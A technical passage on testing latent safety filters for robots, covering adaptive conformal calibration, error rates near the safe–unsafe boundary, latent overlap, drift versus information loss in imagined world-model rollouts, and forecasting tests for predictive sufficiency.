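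The filter sets the radius using an adaptive form of conformal calibration. It chooses the radius so that a fraction *a* of past errors exceed it, with *a* starting at 0.2. If the latest error is larger than the radius, *a* falls by 0.04, which widens the next radius. Otherwise, *a* rises by 0.01. Over a long run, about 20% of errors exceed the radius, even if their distribution keeps changing. A separate set of calibration trajectories determines an upper limit on the radius.

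In the slippery zone, the prediction error rose as soon as the car sped up, and the filter steered the car away from the obstacle. Cao and Bansal then tested a real robot arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. They replayed 20 successful and 20 failed recordings under each of three conditions with each of four filters, 480 runs in total. When the robot received camera images ten steps late, their filter prevented twice as many failures as the best of the other three. When the throw was sudden and forceful, their filter and the one by Seo and colleagues prevented many failures, while the other two prevented almost none.

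Results were more mixed in a simulated task where an arm had to place a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. When Cao and Bansal delayed the observations or changed the model's time step, the filter by Seo and colleagues had the fewest failures, but it often stalled. The adaptive filter completed more trials and still failed much less often than the other two. It takes about 40 milliseconds per step, roughly twice as long as the others, which is fast enough for a robot that acts 15 times a second.

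Cao and Bansal also prove a guarantee, but it is weak at the settings they used on the real robot. For a ten-second run, it ensures that the prediction error exceeds the radius in at most about 56% of steps, with a probability of at least 75%. It also requires the new run to be exchangeable with the calibration runs, and the filter's interventions can break this assumption. Even where the guarantee applies, it covers only errors in predicting the latent, not hazards that the latent omits.

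## Measuring errors near the boundary between safe and unsafe

Suppose that 98% of test states are far from the boundary between safe and unsafe, and a probe classifies all of them correctly. The other 2% lie in a thin band around the boundary, where the probe is no more accurate than a coin flip. Its accuracy is 98% + 1% = 99%. If a robot spends half its time in the band, the same probe is right only 75% of the time, and all its mistakes occur in the band, where the robot has to decide whether to act.

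Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) explain in *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* why safety filters tend to keep a system near the boundary between safe and unsafe states. A filter that intervenes as late as possible allows every action while the value function is positive. Once the value reaches zero, the safe actions are those that hold it at zero, so the system slides along the boundary for as long as the task controller pushes it towards the hazard.

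Such a filter tolerates very little error. *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (Borquez, 2026) simulated a car crossing an enclosure with four round obstacles at 0.3 m/s. The filter had the car's exact state and an exact model of its motion, but it could change the steering only once every 0.1 to 0.4 seconds. When it intervened only at the boundary, the car stayed safe in 5–11 of 100 runs, depending on the interval. When it intervened as soon as any steering command could carry the car across the boundary before the next update, the car stayed safe in 67–86 runs. The car travels 3 cm in 0.1 seconds, so a read-out that places the boundary 3 cm too close to an obstacle could cause similar failures even if its average accuracy is high.

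### Error as a function of the true margin

A more useful evaluation groups the test states by their true safety margin and reports the error rate for each group. Suppose a researcher tests a probe on 10,000 frames of the wax pan and counts a frame as safe if the probe predicts a margin of zero or more.

| True margin (72°C minus the wax temperature) | Frames | Misjudged frames | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
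| Below −3°C | 800 | 0 | 0% |
| −3 to −1°C | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| −1 to 0°C | 100 | 45 | 45% |
| 0 to 1°C | 100 | 35 | 35% |
| 1 to 3°C | 400 | 10 | 2.5% |
| Above 3°C | 8,500 | 0 | 0% |

The probe is 99% accurate overall but 60% accurate within one degree of the limit. If the filter lifts the pan at the last moment, it relies on the probe's accuracy near the limit, not its overall accuracy.

When the read-out has to recognise doomed states, the researcher should sort states by the value function instead of the distance to the hazard. The two cars 20 m from the wall have values of 10 and −20, but sorting by distance would group them together. In *Certified Safety Curation* (2026), a learned safety value was only partly correlated with the distance to the nearest hazard, with rank correlations of 0.43, 0.44 and 0.20 in three layouts of a simulated navigation task. When the researchers set the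 velocity to zero in the same states, the correlations fell to 0.09, 0.27 and 0.15, so the learned value depended on motion as well as position.

Random sampling finds few states near the boundary, but a simulator can produce more. The tester takes one safe state and one unsafe state, labels the state halfway between them, keeps the half in which the label changes, and repeats. Ten rounds shrink a gap of 10 m to about 1 cm. *Contract2Reach* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar search to choose training states for a learned value function. For a car on a track, *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) found that training on uniform samples produced an overly optimistic safe set, while training on the same number of samples concentrated near the boundary recovered the set's shape. Testing on such samples measures the error near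 the boundary, but not how often the robot will reach those states.

### Missed hazards and false alarms

The probe in the table missed 55 hazards and raised 45 false alarms. The misses are 0.55% of all frames, 5.5% of the unsafe frames and 0.61% of the frames the probe classifies as safe. Published "false safe" rates use different denominators. Nakamura and colleagues divide by all states, whereas Lee and colleagues divide by the states classified as safe. Conformal calibration limits the share of hazards that a filter misses. If a paper reports all four counts (correct and incorrect, for safe and unsafe states), readers can calculate any of these rates.

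Counting missed unsafe steps and false alarms separately can also change the interpretation of a result. Kim and colleagues had two world models predict the wax task 16 steps ahead and compared the predicted safety labels with the real ones. The model with colour images alone had an F1 of 0.899, and the model that also received infrared images had 0.986. Their F1 treats "safe" as the class to detect, and about 90% of the steps were safe. The whole gain came from false alarms, which fell from about 17% of safe steps to 0.4%. Their counts imply that the colour model missed about 18% of unsafe steps and the infrared model about 20%, a difference that means little with so few test recordings.

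Even separate rates can miss errors in the boundary's shape. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026), which compares methods for computing safe sets, therefore reports both rates and plots each predicted boundary over the true one. Lee and colleagues compared predicted and true boundaries on 100 two-dimensional slices of a 40-dimensional system's state space. Of the states that an existing method, MPC-DeepReach, classified as safe, only 0.25% led to failure. But its predicted boundary had the wrong number of curves on 72 slices and was missing from nine. Their own method, Contract2Reach, had the wrong number of curves on 27 slices, though 3.04% of the states it classified as safe led to failure.

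These slices fill a negligible part of a 40-dimensional space, so errors on them hardly affect an average over the whole space, but those errors matter if the system operates there. A team that knows which routes its planner takes can check the boundary along them, provided a simulator or an exact solution supplies the true boundary.

### The largest overestimate and the threshold shift

For a probe that predicts the margin, two further numbers describe its worst mistakes. Write ĥ(z) for the margin predicted from latent z, and h(x) for the true margin of the physical state x. Then

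largest overestimate = max over test states of [ĥ(z) − h(x)],

threshold shift = max over unsafe test states of ĥ(z).

Accepting only states with a predicted margin above the threshold shift removes every miss in the test set, and any smaller shift would leave at least one. The shift is always less than the largest overestimate of the margin, because the true margin h(x) is negative in an unsafe state.

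Suppose the worst miss in the wax test is a pan at 74°C that the probe reads as 2.5°C below the limit. The probe overestimates the margin by 4.5°C, and the threshold must shift by 2.5°C to catch the pan. If the probe is roughly right about the safe frames, and those frames are spread evenly within each row of the table, this shift raises the number of safe frames refused from 45 to about 400 of 9,000. If the next-worst miss had a predicted margin of 1.2°C, a shift of that size would raise the number to only about 140. A single frame then accounts for about 260 of the refusals, so the researcher should check whether its label is correct before accepting the extra refusals.

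Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, found the same sensitivity in a learned value function for three cars that must avoid one another. They sample N states from the set that the value function accepts, simulate each one and count the failures, k. With confidence 1 − β, the share of accepted states that are unsafe is at most ε if

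Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β, summed over i = 0, …, k,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from N. With no failures and β = 5%, this gives the 3/N rule from the previous section. When they shifted the threshold until no sampled state failed, the certified safe set had a volume of 0.56, at a safety level of 99.999%. Accepting a level of 99.974% raised the volume to 0.81. The safe set grew by 45%, but the permitted share of unsafe states grew 26-fold. Whether that is a good exchange depends on the application, so it helps to report refusals at several miss rates as well as at zero.

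The threshold shift is enough for a filter that only has to separate safe from unsafe states. The largest overestimate matters for a proof that uses the predicted margin itself, because the margin in a latent certificate must never exceed the physical state's true margin. Subtracting the largest overestimate from every prediction ensures this on the test set, but new states may have larger overestimates. In the two-coordinate example that Mootz and colleagues use for latent certificates, the margin predicted from the latent is always 1, while the true margin is 1 − ℓx₂, where ℓ is a positive constant and x₂ is the coordinate that the encoder drops. The overestimate is therefore ℓx₂, which grows without limit as x₂ does. Longer tests would keep revealing larger overestimates, and no fixed correction would be enough.

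### Overlap: refusals that the latent forces

All these measurements depend on both the read-out and the latent. The overlap that Mootz and colleagues calculated for the maze instead shows how many refusals a filter of limited resolution must make because of the latent itself.

The study used logged transitions, each with a latent, an action and a safety label. Continuous latents almost never repeat exactly, so the study divided the latents into 100 groups using k-means clustering, and the actions into nine bins. Each combination of a latent group and an action bin is a cell, and the overlap is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains a hazard.

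Suppose a filter makes one decision for each cell and must reject every logged hazard. Let cell j contain aⱼ safe transitions and bⱼ hazards.

1. The filter must refuse every cell with bⱼ ≥ 1, since accepting the cell would accept its hazards.
2. Refusing those cells also refuses all the safe transitions in them, which number Σ aⱼ over the cells with bⱼ ≥ 1.
3. Dividing by the total number of safe transitions gives the overlap, so the filter must refuse at least that share.

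A filter that refuses only those cells refuses exactly that share, so no filter of this kind can do better.

| Cell | Safe transitions | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0 |
| B | 50 | 1 |
| C | 10 | 30 |

In this example, the filter must refuse cells B and C, and the overlap is 60%. If the filter is allowed to miss one of the 31 hazards, it can accept cell B and refuse only 10% of safe transitions. A high overlap therefore does not mean that a filter allowed a small miss rate must refuse nearly everything.

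In the maze, the 96,000 training transitions average about 107 per cell, and 16.8% of them are hazards. If hazards were scattered at random, nearly every cell would contain one. The planner's latent had an overlap of 96–97%, so at this resolution it did little better than a latent with no information about safety.

The overlap depends on cell size. It is 100% for any latent if all transitions share one cell, and zero if each transition has its own. When Mootz and colleagues used 200 cells instead of 100, the overlap for the planner's latent fell to 84–86%, still more than twice the figure for the separate safety encoder. That gap was wide at every cell size they tried, but smaller differences are less reliable. A third latent, from a world model trained with safety labels, had an overlap at least as high as the planner's with 50 cells but a lower one with 200. Adding data can also turn a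 clean cell into a mixed one, so comparisons need to use the same transitions and the same number of cells.

The guarantee of no misses covers only the logged data. On new transitions, a filter built from the safety encoder's cells missed 1.1–1.3% of hazards and blocked 42–44% of safe actions. Mootz and colleagues use overlap to compare latents and a trained classifier for the filter they deploy. Overlap is easier to measure in practice than the fiber defect, which is how far true safety can fall within one fiber, because it requires only labels, not the true state.

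### Three ways to use safety labels in training

Mootz and colleagues compared three existing designs for a latent safety filter. The first leaves the world model unchanged and trains a classifier on its latent, as Kim and colleagues did. The second adds safety labels to the world model's training. Mootz and colleagues place the filter by Seo and colleagues in this group. The third trains a separate encoder on safety labels and runs it beside the unchanged world model. For this design, they cite *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (2025) as an example.

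In the maze, an action consists of five pushes on the ball. The action counts as a hazard if the ball touches a wall or the block during the pushes or while it brakes afterwards. The world model and the safety encoder both receive two consecutive camera images and the ball's position and velocity. For each design, Mootz and colleagues trained the same kind of small classifier and used conformal calibration to set its threshold for a 2% miss rate.

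| | Planner's latent | World model trained with labels | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Scene pairs with both decisions correct | 0% | 10% | 86% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| All hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Hazards caused by the block accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |

The filter on the planner's latent could miss so many block hazards and still meet its overall limit because most hazards involve only the walls. Block hazards make up about 12% of all hazards if every missed hazard was a block hazard, and less if some of the misses involved walls. A test report should therefore give the miss rate for each kind of hazard as well as the overall rate.

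Two comparisons suggest that some of the extra refusals with the planner's latent come from the classifier. The same kind of classifier still refused 25.9% of safe actions when given the full physical state, including the block's position. That rate is much closer to the planner's latent's than to the safety encoder's. The classifier refused 55.6% when given only the ball's position and velocity, which is more than with the planner's latent, even though that latent also lacks the block. How a latent arranges its information therefore affects how well a small classifier can use it. The safety encoder may lead to fewer refusals partly because its training arranged the latent for this task.

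The safety encoder's advantage also depends on the permitted miss rate. At 0.2%, the filter using the planner's latent refused 66.8% of safe actions, while the filter using the safety encoder's latent refused 28.0%. At 20%, both refused about 4%. All the encoders and classifiers learned from an earlier set of labels that did not count contacts during the pushes, so some of the errors may come from the labels.

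Mootz and colleagues then ran the same planner with each filter in 150 episodes, 109 of which had a reachable goal. Without a filter, the ball reached 72% of those goals, but 48% of all episodes ended in a contact. With the filter on the planner's latent, the ball reached 39% of the goals, and 4% of episodes ended in a contact. Adding labels to the world model's training lowered these figures to 32% and 1%. With the separate encoder, the ball reached 72% of the goals, and 7% of episodes ended in a contact.

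The separate encoder thus gave the best balance between avoiding contacts and reaching the goal, although it did not have the fewest contacts. A filter can avoid contacts by keeping the ball from moving, and the filter on the planner's latent left the ball short of the goal in 61% of the episodes with a reachable goal, compared with 22% for the separate encoder. These results come from one small maze with one movable obstacle, so they do not establish that a separate encoder is the best choice on a real robot, where there are more hazards and the labels may cover only some of them.

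### Scene pairs as a test for lost information

The clearest evidence that the planner's latent lacks the block comes from pairs of observations that differ only in a feature that changes the safety label. If the encoder gives both observations nearly the same latent, a probe has almost nothing to distinguish them by, so the test doesn't depend on finding a good probe.

To build the 600 maze pairs, Mootz and colleagues simulated each combination of ball position, velocity and action with the block in two places. They kept a combination if braking from the start could have prevented contact in both scenes but the action was a hazard in only one. They then drew the pairs at random from 1,794 candidates. The ball's position and velocity were identical within each pair, so only the images could reveal the difference.

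They then divided the distance between the two latents in a pair by the typical distance between hazardous scenes from different pairs. The median ratio was 0.000012 for the planner's latent, 0.011 for the world model trained with labels and 0.88 for the separate encoder. The classifier's score on the planner's latent differed by at most 0.00016 within any pair, which explains why its filter always made the same decision for both scenes.

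A ratio of 0.000012 is not zero, so the test does not prove that the two scenes share a fiber. An extremely sensitive read-out might still separate them. The tester also needs to rule out sensor loss by confirming that the original observations differ. In the maze, the separate encoder's success confirms that they do.

Researchers in other fields have used the same idea. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) formally defines it for classifiers as two inputs that have different true labels but produce the same network output. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020), experts make small edits to language-test examples to change the correct answer. According to the paper, these sets give only an upper bound on how well a model's decisions follow the true boundary. Similarly, a latent that separates every block pair may still confuse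 scenes that differ in another feature, such as whether a door is open.

A tester without a simulator can search existing robot recordings for pairs of frames with similar latents, similar proposed actions and opposite safety labels. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) used a related search to find pairs of images that CLIP, an image encoder trained with text, represents almost identically but another encoder, DINOv2, does not. It required a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. The paired robot frames will usually differ in more than one way, and some will have wrong labels, so someone has to inspect each pair before treating it as evidence that the latents lost safety information. The search also cannot find hazards that never occurred in the recordings.

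## Comparing encoded observations with imagined rollouts

In latent safety filters, such as those of Nakamura and colleagues and Kim and colleagues, a failure classifier learns from real observations but is then applied to imagined latents. Kim and colleagues trained their filters on rollouts of at most 16 steps, which helps keep the rollouts stable. Even so, a probe that finds nearly every hazard in encoded latents may miss many in the imagined latents that a planner or a proof uses.

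### Lost information and drift

A probe can fail on imagined latents for two reasons. The dynamics model may have lost the information, or the latents may have drifted, so that the information is still there but in a form that was not in the probe's training data.

Suppose a latent stores a car's speed, and a probe fitted to encoded latents classifies a car as fast if the stored number is above 15. Two cars drive at a steady 10 and 20 m/s. After ten imagined steps, an inaccurate dynamics model has halved both numbers, to 5 and 10. The probe classifies both cars as slow, though a new probe with a threshold of 7.5 would tell them apart. If the model had moved both numbers to 15 instead, no probe could distinguish the two cars.

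Refitting the probe is an easy way to correct for drift, but it doesn't recover lost information. Preventing that loss requires a better dynamics model or a shorter planning horizon.

### The two-by-two test

To find out which has happened, a researcher fits one probe to encoded latents and another to imagined ones, then tests each probe on both kinds:

1. Take labelled recordings that the world model has not trained on, and split them by recording.
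2. From each starting frame, encode the history and run the dynamics forward k steps under the recorded actions. The result is the imagined latent.
3. Encode the real observations up to that same later moment. The result is the encoded latent.
4. Label both latents with the true value of the predicate at that moment.
5. Fit two probes of the same design, one to each kind of latent, and score both on both kinds from the held-out recordings.
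6. Repeat for every depth k up to the planner's horizon, and plot the four error rates against k.

The fourth step is the easiest to get wrong. The label has to describe what really happened under the same actions. If it came from the model's decoded image, a probe would score well for matching the model's forecast even when that forecast was wrong. For recorded actions, the recorded outcome provides the label. For actions chosen by a planner, a simulator can restore the starting state and run them to get the label, but on a real robot only the plans it executes can be labelled.

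The table gives invented balanced accuracies after ten steps for four world models.

| What happened in the rollout | Fitted on encoded, tested on encoded | Fitted on encoded, tested on imagined | Fitted on imagined, tested on imagined | Fitted on imagined, tested on encoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information kept in the same form | 95% | 93% | 94% | 94% |
| Drift | 95% | 60% | 92% | 58% |
| One of two copies lost | 95% | 60% | 92% | 92% |
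| Information lost | 95% | 58% | 59% | 56% |

The first three scores divide the original probe's drop in accuracy into drift, which is the part that refitting recovers, and loss, which is the remainder. In the second row, accuracy drops 35 points, from 95% to 60%. Refitting recovers 32 of those points, and the other 3 are loss. In the last row, accuracy drops 37 points and refitting recovers only 1.

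The last column distinguishes the second row from the third. An encoded latent may represent speed in two ways, for example as a separate number and as the difference between two stored positions. If the dynamics preserve only the positions, a probe that relied on the separate number will fail in a rollout. A probe fitted to imagined latents will work on both encoded and imagined latents, so it is the one to install.

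The refitted probe can also score low because it is weak or because of sensor loss. A high score can be misleading too, because an imagined latent contains information about the actions that produced it. A probe trained only on the actions shows how much of the score the actions explain.

The curves are comparable only if every depth uses the same starting frames. Otherwise the mix of states changes with depth, because long rollouts cannot start near the end of a recording. It also helps to plot missed hazards at the threshold the filter will use, because a metric based only on ranking would not change under drift that raises every predicted margin equally. If the threshold comes from conformal calibration, the hazards used for calibration should be imagined latents of the same depth.

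### Encoded latents that match, rollouts that do not

In *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap*, Kwon, Delavari and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly imagined rollouts lose information about obstacles in a simulated driving task. They trained a small network to detect obstacles from encoded latents, then applied it unchanged to imagined ones. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random obstacle scene above a random clear one, was 0.85 on encoded latents, 0.79 after one imagined step and 0.71 after 15. A planner using the world model hit or failed to pass every obstacle unless the simulator gave it the obstacles' positions.

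Kwon and colleagues argue that the dynamics must be at fault because the probe stayed the same, though they acknowledge that an unchanged probe also fails when latents drift. They note that a constant offset would cause a single drop at the first step, whereas the score kept falling. But drift can grow as the rollout gets longer, so a steady decline fits either explanation. They also had no labels for what would have happened under the planned actions. If those actions would have taken the car past the obstacle, an accurate latent should have stopped encoding the obstacle. The experiment covers one trained model.

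*UWM-JEPA* (Radha and Goktas, 2026) compares two JEPAs on a simulated spring system whose velocity is hidden. One, also called UWM-JEPA, stores its latent as a density matrix, which comes from quantum mechanics and can represent a weighted mixture of possible hidden states. Its dynamics can rotate this matrix but cannot erase information from it. The other model uses an ordinary vector and an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. Linear probes on encoded latents recovered the hidden velocity about equally well for both models, with an R² of 0.901 for UWM-JEPA and 0.894 for the LSTM.

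Radha and Goktas then ran both models without observations. The table shows, in hundredths, how much lower a frozen probe's R² was on the imagined latents than on the encoded latents for the same moment.

| Imagined steps | UWM-JEPA | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 41 |
| 3 | 7 | 68 |
| 5 | 9 | 1 |

The losses of 41 and 68 points that the paper's abstract reports for "baselines" both come from a single LSTM at different depths. By the fifth step, the depth used to train both models, the LSTM had lost less than UWM-JEPA. At 10 and 20 steps, the results were too noisy to rank them.

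In a rollout without observations, the latent at step 5 is computed from the latent at step 3, so it can't regain information that was lost by step 3. Since the LSTM recovered at step 5, most of the 68-point loss must have been drift. Radha and Goktas similarly attribute the uneven curve to the geometry of the predictor and the probe. A probe refitted at step 3 would probably have scored much better and reduced UWM-JEPA's advantage at short depths.

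A second task was to predict whether the hidden velocity would be positive after five steps under a given sequence of actions. For one version of the LSTM, the read-out was right 87% of the time on encoded latents and 48% on imagined ones. Always guessing the more common answer would score 53%. UWM-JEPA reached 77%. Recurrent networks trained directly on this task reached 94–96%, so the observations and actions contained the answer. The encoder and the sensors therefore did not cause the LSTM's failure, though without a refitted probe the cause could again be loss or drift.

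### Read-outs trained on imagined latents

In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, Singh (2026) trained a small network to estimate how many frames apart two images were, given their latents. Frame distance is not a safety predicate, but the same mismatch between encoded and imagined latents applies. Singh tested two trained copies of LeWM in a simulated pair of rooms, replacing one latent in each test pair with an imagined one. The average error rose by 3%, from 12.5 to 12.9 frames, for Singh's own reproduction of LeWM, and by 74%, from 10.4 to 18.0 frames, for the copy released by LeWM's developers. The released copy also predicted dynamics less accurately, with a one-step error about three and a half times that of the reproduction.

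Singh then retrained the read-out for the released copy on both real and imagined latents. Its error was 7.4 frames on real latents and 8.2 on imagined ones, an 11% gap. The retrained read-out had a lower error on imagined latents than the original had on real ones, so most of the information was still present in the imagined latents, and drift explains most of the 74% gap. The result comes from one environment and one training run per copy, but the difference between the copies is still a reason for caution, because a team that tested only the first would have seen no problem.

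Training the read-out on both encoded and imagined latents cannot always work. In the car example, the imagined latent of the fast car and the encoded latent of a real slow car both store 10. A read-out that receives only this number must give the same answer for both. To give different answers, it would also need the rollout depth as input, and even that helps only if the dynamics model makes the same error every time.

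Singh also argues that drift affects a linear read-out less than it affects a network. There is reason to expect this. If a latent shifts by e, a linear probe's output changes by exactly w·e, so drift perpendicular to w has no effect and the remaining drift changes the output in proportion to its size. A network's output can change much more steeply in regions where it had no training examples. But Singh infers the difference from planning results and gives no error for the linear read-out on imagined latents. Also, one read-out estimated position and the other estimated separation in time.

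*Rollout-Decoded Reconstruction for Long-Horizon Prediction in Latent World Models* (Shah and Shrestha, 2026) measures drift and decoding error together, using a chaotic equation in which small errors grow quickly. Decoders in world models normally train on latents no more than one predicted step from an observation. Shah and Shrestha also decoded whole rollouts during training and penalised any difference from what really happened. The decoded error passed a standard limit after about 39 steps with the usual training and about 70 with theirs.

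They also measured the distance between each imagined latent and the encoded latent for the same moment, on a scale where 1 is the typical distance between unrelated states. After 39 steps, it was 0.39 with the usual training and 0.33 with theirs. When both models had drifted by 0.3, the usual decoder's error was 0.38 and theirs was 0.28. The extra training thus reduced drift and made the decoder more accurate on drifted latents. Shah and Shrestha cannot say how much each effect contributed, since the new loss changed the encoder, dynamics and decoder at once, and they tested only one system. Distance alone would not separate these effects either, because an imagined latent can lie far from the encoded one when it is unfamiliar or when it describes a familiar but wrong state.

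A decoder can also provide a rough check on whether predicted latents still describe the scene. In *Mind the Gap*, Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026) added a second predictor to LeWM that takes longer steps, and trained a decoder on both encoded and predicted latents from Push-T. The mean squared pixel error was 0.0040 for encoded latents and 0.0097 for predicted ones. Structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images, was 0.991 and 0.983, respectively. They reasonably conclude that the predicted latents had not lost the scene altogether. This check is too coarse for a safety predicate. Most of a Push-T image is background, so moving a small object a few pixels across a forbidden line would barely change either score.

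### Plausible but false futures

In the car example, the forecast wrongly halves the speed, but the resulting latent is the same as that of a real car at 10 m/s. The probe correctly reads this latent as slow, so the forecast error can't be detected from either the latent or the probe's confidence.

*MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) defines two kinds of false future: states that no action could produce from the current one, as when a wall dissolves, and states that a different action could have produced. A model makes the second kind of error if it predicts that the wax pan will be in the air when the planned action leaves it on the hotplate. The probe then correctly decodes a safe temperature from a predicted state that will not occur.

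Alrasheed and colleagues trained a network on real transitions to estimate how far a predicted latent would have to move to become a plausible successor of the current one. In two simulated navigation tasks, it detected false predictions with an AUC of up to 0.80. The detector does not use the action, so it is suited to the first kind of error. They derived a second term that checks the action, but it added little in their simulators. Ignoring the action could matter more for safety, since a planner would tend to select predicted states that are safe but reachable by some other action. They also report that part of the prediction error lies along directions in which real latents vary, so no plausibility test can detect it.

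In one version of this failure, a model predicts an average future regardless of the action. Hansen and Wang test for this by shuffling the actions between examples. If the prediction error hardly changes, the model was not using the actions. Radha and Goktas found one cause in how JEPAs are trained. The target for each prediction comes from an encoder that has already processed the real future frames, so the model can match it without using the action. In their first version of UWM-JEPA, the part of the dynamics that depended on the action shrank to about 3% of the size of the rest. Training against simulated outcomes of other actions made the two parts equal in size, but that requires a simulator.

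Searching for good predicted futures makes a planner more likely to find false ones. Caselli and colleagues compared rollouts under recorded actions with rollouts under actions their planner chose, each in two long steps towards a goal. The recorded actions had actually led to the goal, yet the final predicted latent differed from the goal latent by a mean squared error of 0.216, compared with only 0.011 under the planner's actions. At the intermediate step, the error relative to the recorded latent was 0.347 under the planner's actions and 0.081 under the recorded ones. A different route could explain some of the planner's intermediate error, but its decoded intermediate images were also blurred and often did not show a reachable arrangement. The images became sharper when Caselli and colleagues restricted the search to actions resembling recorded ones.

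The two-by-two test detects when the model wrongly imagines a safe future, because the label comes from the real outcome and the probe's "safe" answer counts as a missed hazard. But it detects these errors only for the kinds of action in the test set. A test on recorded actions would have missed most of the failures in Push-T, so the rollouts should include plans that the planner selects.

### Recurrent models without observations

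While images arrive, each one corrects the latent state towards the real state. Any quantity that the encoder can extract from every frame therefore looks reliably encoded in a probe's results, even if the dynamics never learned to maintain it. When observations stop, a recurrent model can still use its summary of the past, but it no longer receives these corrections.

An experiment with the recurrent model DreamerV3 shows such a loss. Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2026), in *StarWM*, built a simple world in which an object changes colour, shape and size according to the agent's actions, while its position and the video behind it change at random. The starting state and the actions therefore determine the object's colour, shape and size 15 steps later. They trained probes on encoded latents and on latents imagined 15 steps ahead. DreamerV3's latents at first recorded the object's position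 almost perfectly, though it was useless for prediction, but their record of its shape collapsed during the rollout. Because probes were trained on both kinds of latents, this collapse is more likely to reflect loss than drift. Their own model, which mainly reconstructs the parts of the image that are predictable or respond to actions, kept all three properties almost intact.

Recurrent rollouts can also be wrong while still looking normal. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) trained the type of recurrent model used in Dreamer on four simulated movement tasks, five times each, and ran it for 50 steps without observations. They measured the true error by carrying out the same actions in the simulator and comparing body positions. Rollouts that began in unfamiliar states moved back towards familiar regions of the latent space while the physical error remained high.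 A model that predicted joint positions directly became erratic in the same situation, which is easier to notice. The recurrent models also overestimated reward, apparently because the familiar regions corresponded to successful behaviour. A safety probe might similarly overestimate safety if most of the training data were safe.

This weakens filters that treat disagreement between networks as a sign of danger, such as the one by Seo and colleagues. In the experiments by Berger and colleagues, disagreement was high at the start of an unfamiliar rollout but soon fell to normal levels. A filter that checks every step could still catch those first steps. From familiar starting states, disagreement stayed low throughout while the error grew, so the filter would have had no warning. Kwon and colleagues found a similar weakness in their driving model, where disagreement distinguished obstacle scenes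 from clear ones with an AUC of 0.52, about chance. The warning signals that Hansen and Wang tested did much better, but on a transformer and over clips of 24 frames, so the weakness may be specific to recurrent models or to longer rollouts.

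## Testing whether the latent predicts future safety

The rollout tests in the previous section measure how much of an encoded latent's information survives when the model runs forward. Predictive sufficiency requires the encoded latent to contain enough information to forecast a failure, which those tests don't measure.

### The definition

Let z be the latent at some moment, let a₁, …, a_K be the planned actions, and let Y₁, …, Y_K be the predicate's values after each action. The latent is predictively sufficient up to horizon K if

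P(Y₁, …, Y_K | z, a₁, …, a_K) = P(Y₁, …, Y_K | history, a₁, …, a_K)

for every history and every plan. Given the latent and the plan, the next K values are then independent of the earlier history.

Decoding the predicate now does not guarantee this, as the position-only latent of the two cars shows.

A latent can also be sufficient for predicting future safety when present safety can't be decoded from it. Suppose the car is a bus with standing passengers, and the predicate is that it never brakes harder than 4 m/s². The bus's speed and the planned braking determine whether it will stay within the limit, so a latent that stores only speed is sufficient. But that latent omits the current braking, so no probe can decode from it whether the bus is exceeding the limit now. A safety filter needs a latent that captures both present and future safety, because its value function is the smaller of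 the current margin and the best value reachable later.

### The forecasting test

To test a latent, a researcher trains three forecasters and compares their losses:

1. Collect starting frames from recordings that the world model has not trained on, and split them by recording. For each frame, store the latent, the next k actions and the true value of the predicate k steps later.
2. Train a forecaster on the latent and the actions, and measure its cross-entropy on held-out recordings.
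3. Train a second forecaster that also receives the earlier observations and actions.
4. Train a third that also receives the physical state at the starting frame, from a simulator or an extra sensor.
5. Repeat for every k up to the planner's horizon.

| Adding the history lowers the loss | Adding the physical state lowers it further | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The latent dropped information that the history contains |
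| Yes | Yes | The latent dropped information, and the sensors also missed some |
| No | Yes | The latent kept what the history offers, but the sensors missed something |
| No | No | The latent is sufficient at this horizon, or the forecasters are too weak |

Suppose the two cars are equally common at 20 m from the wall and both drivers brake fully. Given only its position, a car has a probability of 1/2 of hitting the wall within two seconds, so the first forecaster's loss is 1 bit. The second forecaster can calculate the speed from two successive positions, so its loss is zero.

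The fall in loss estimates how many bits the history adds to the latent, but it is neither an upper nor a lower bound, because both forecasters are imperfect. If the forecaster that sees only the latent is weak, the history may help only because it presents the same information in an easier form. If the forecaster that also sees the history overfits its larger input, the loss may not fall even when the history is useful. It therefore makes sense to tune both equally hard, and to check that the history lowers the loss when the researcher deliberately removes information from the latent.

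The extra inputs must all date from the starting frame or earlier, because a later sensor reading could reveal the outcome. For this reason, when Kim and colleagues tested forecasts that used a touch sensor, they held its last reading fixed throughout the rollout.

Passing the test at one horizon is little evidence that a latent will pass at longer ones. One second after both drivers brake, the faster car is still 2.5 m from the wall, so neither car has hit it. The position-only latent forecasts "no contact" perfectly at that horizon, and adding the history doesn't improve the forecast. The latent fails only when the test extends past 1.2 seconds, when the faster car hits the wall. The value function has no time limit, so a forecasting test alone cannot cover everything the function has to represent.

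### Why the recorded actions must vary

The test can also pass an inadequate latent if the recorded actions depended on information that the latent lacks. Suppose the driver can see the speedometer and starts braking 20 m from the wall, fully if the car is moving at 20 m/s but at only 3 m/s² if it is moving at 10 m/s. The slower car stops after about 17 m, and the faster one crashes. In these recordings, full braking always comes before a crash and gentle braking never does. A forecaster that receives only position and braking therefore makes no mistakes, even on held-out recordings of the same driver, and adding the history cannot improve its forecasts.

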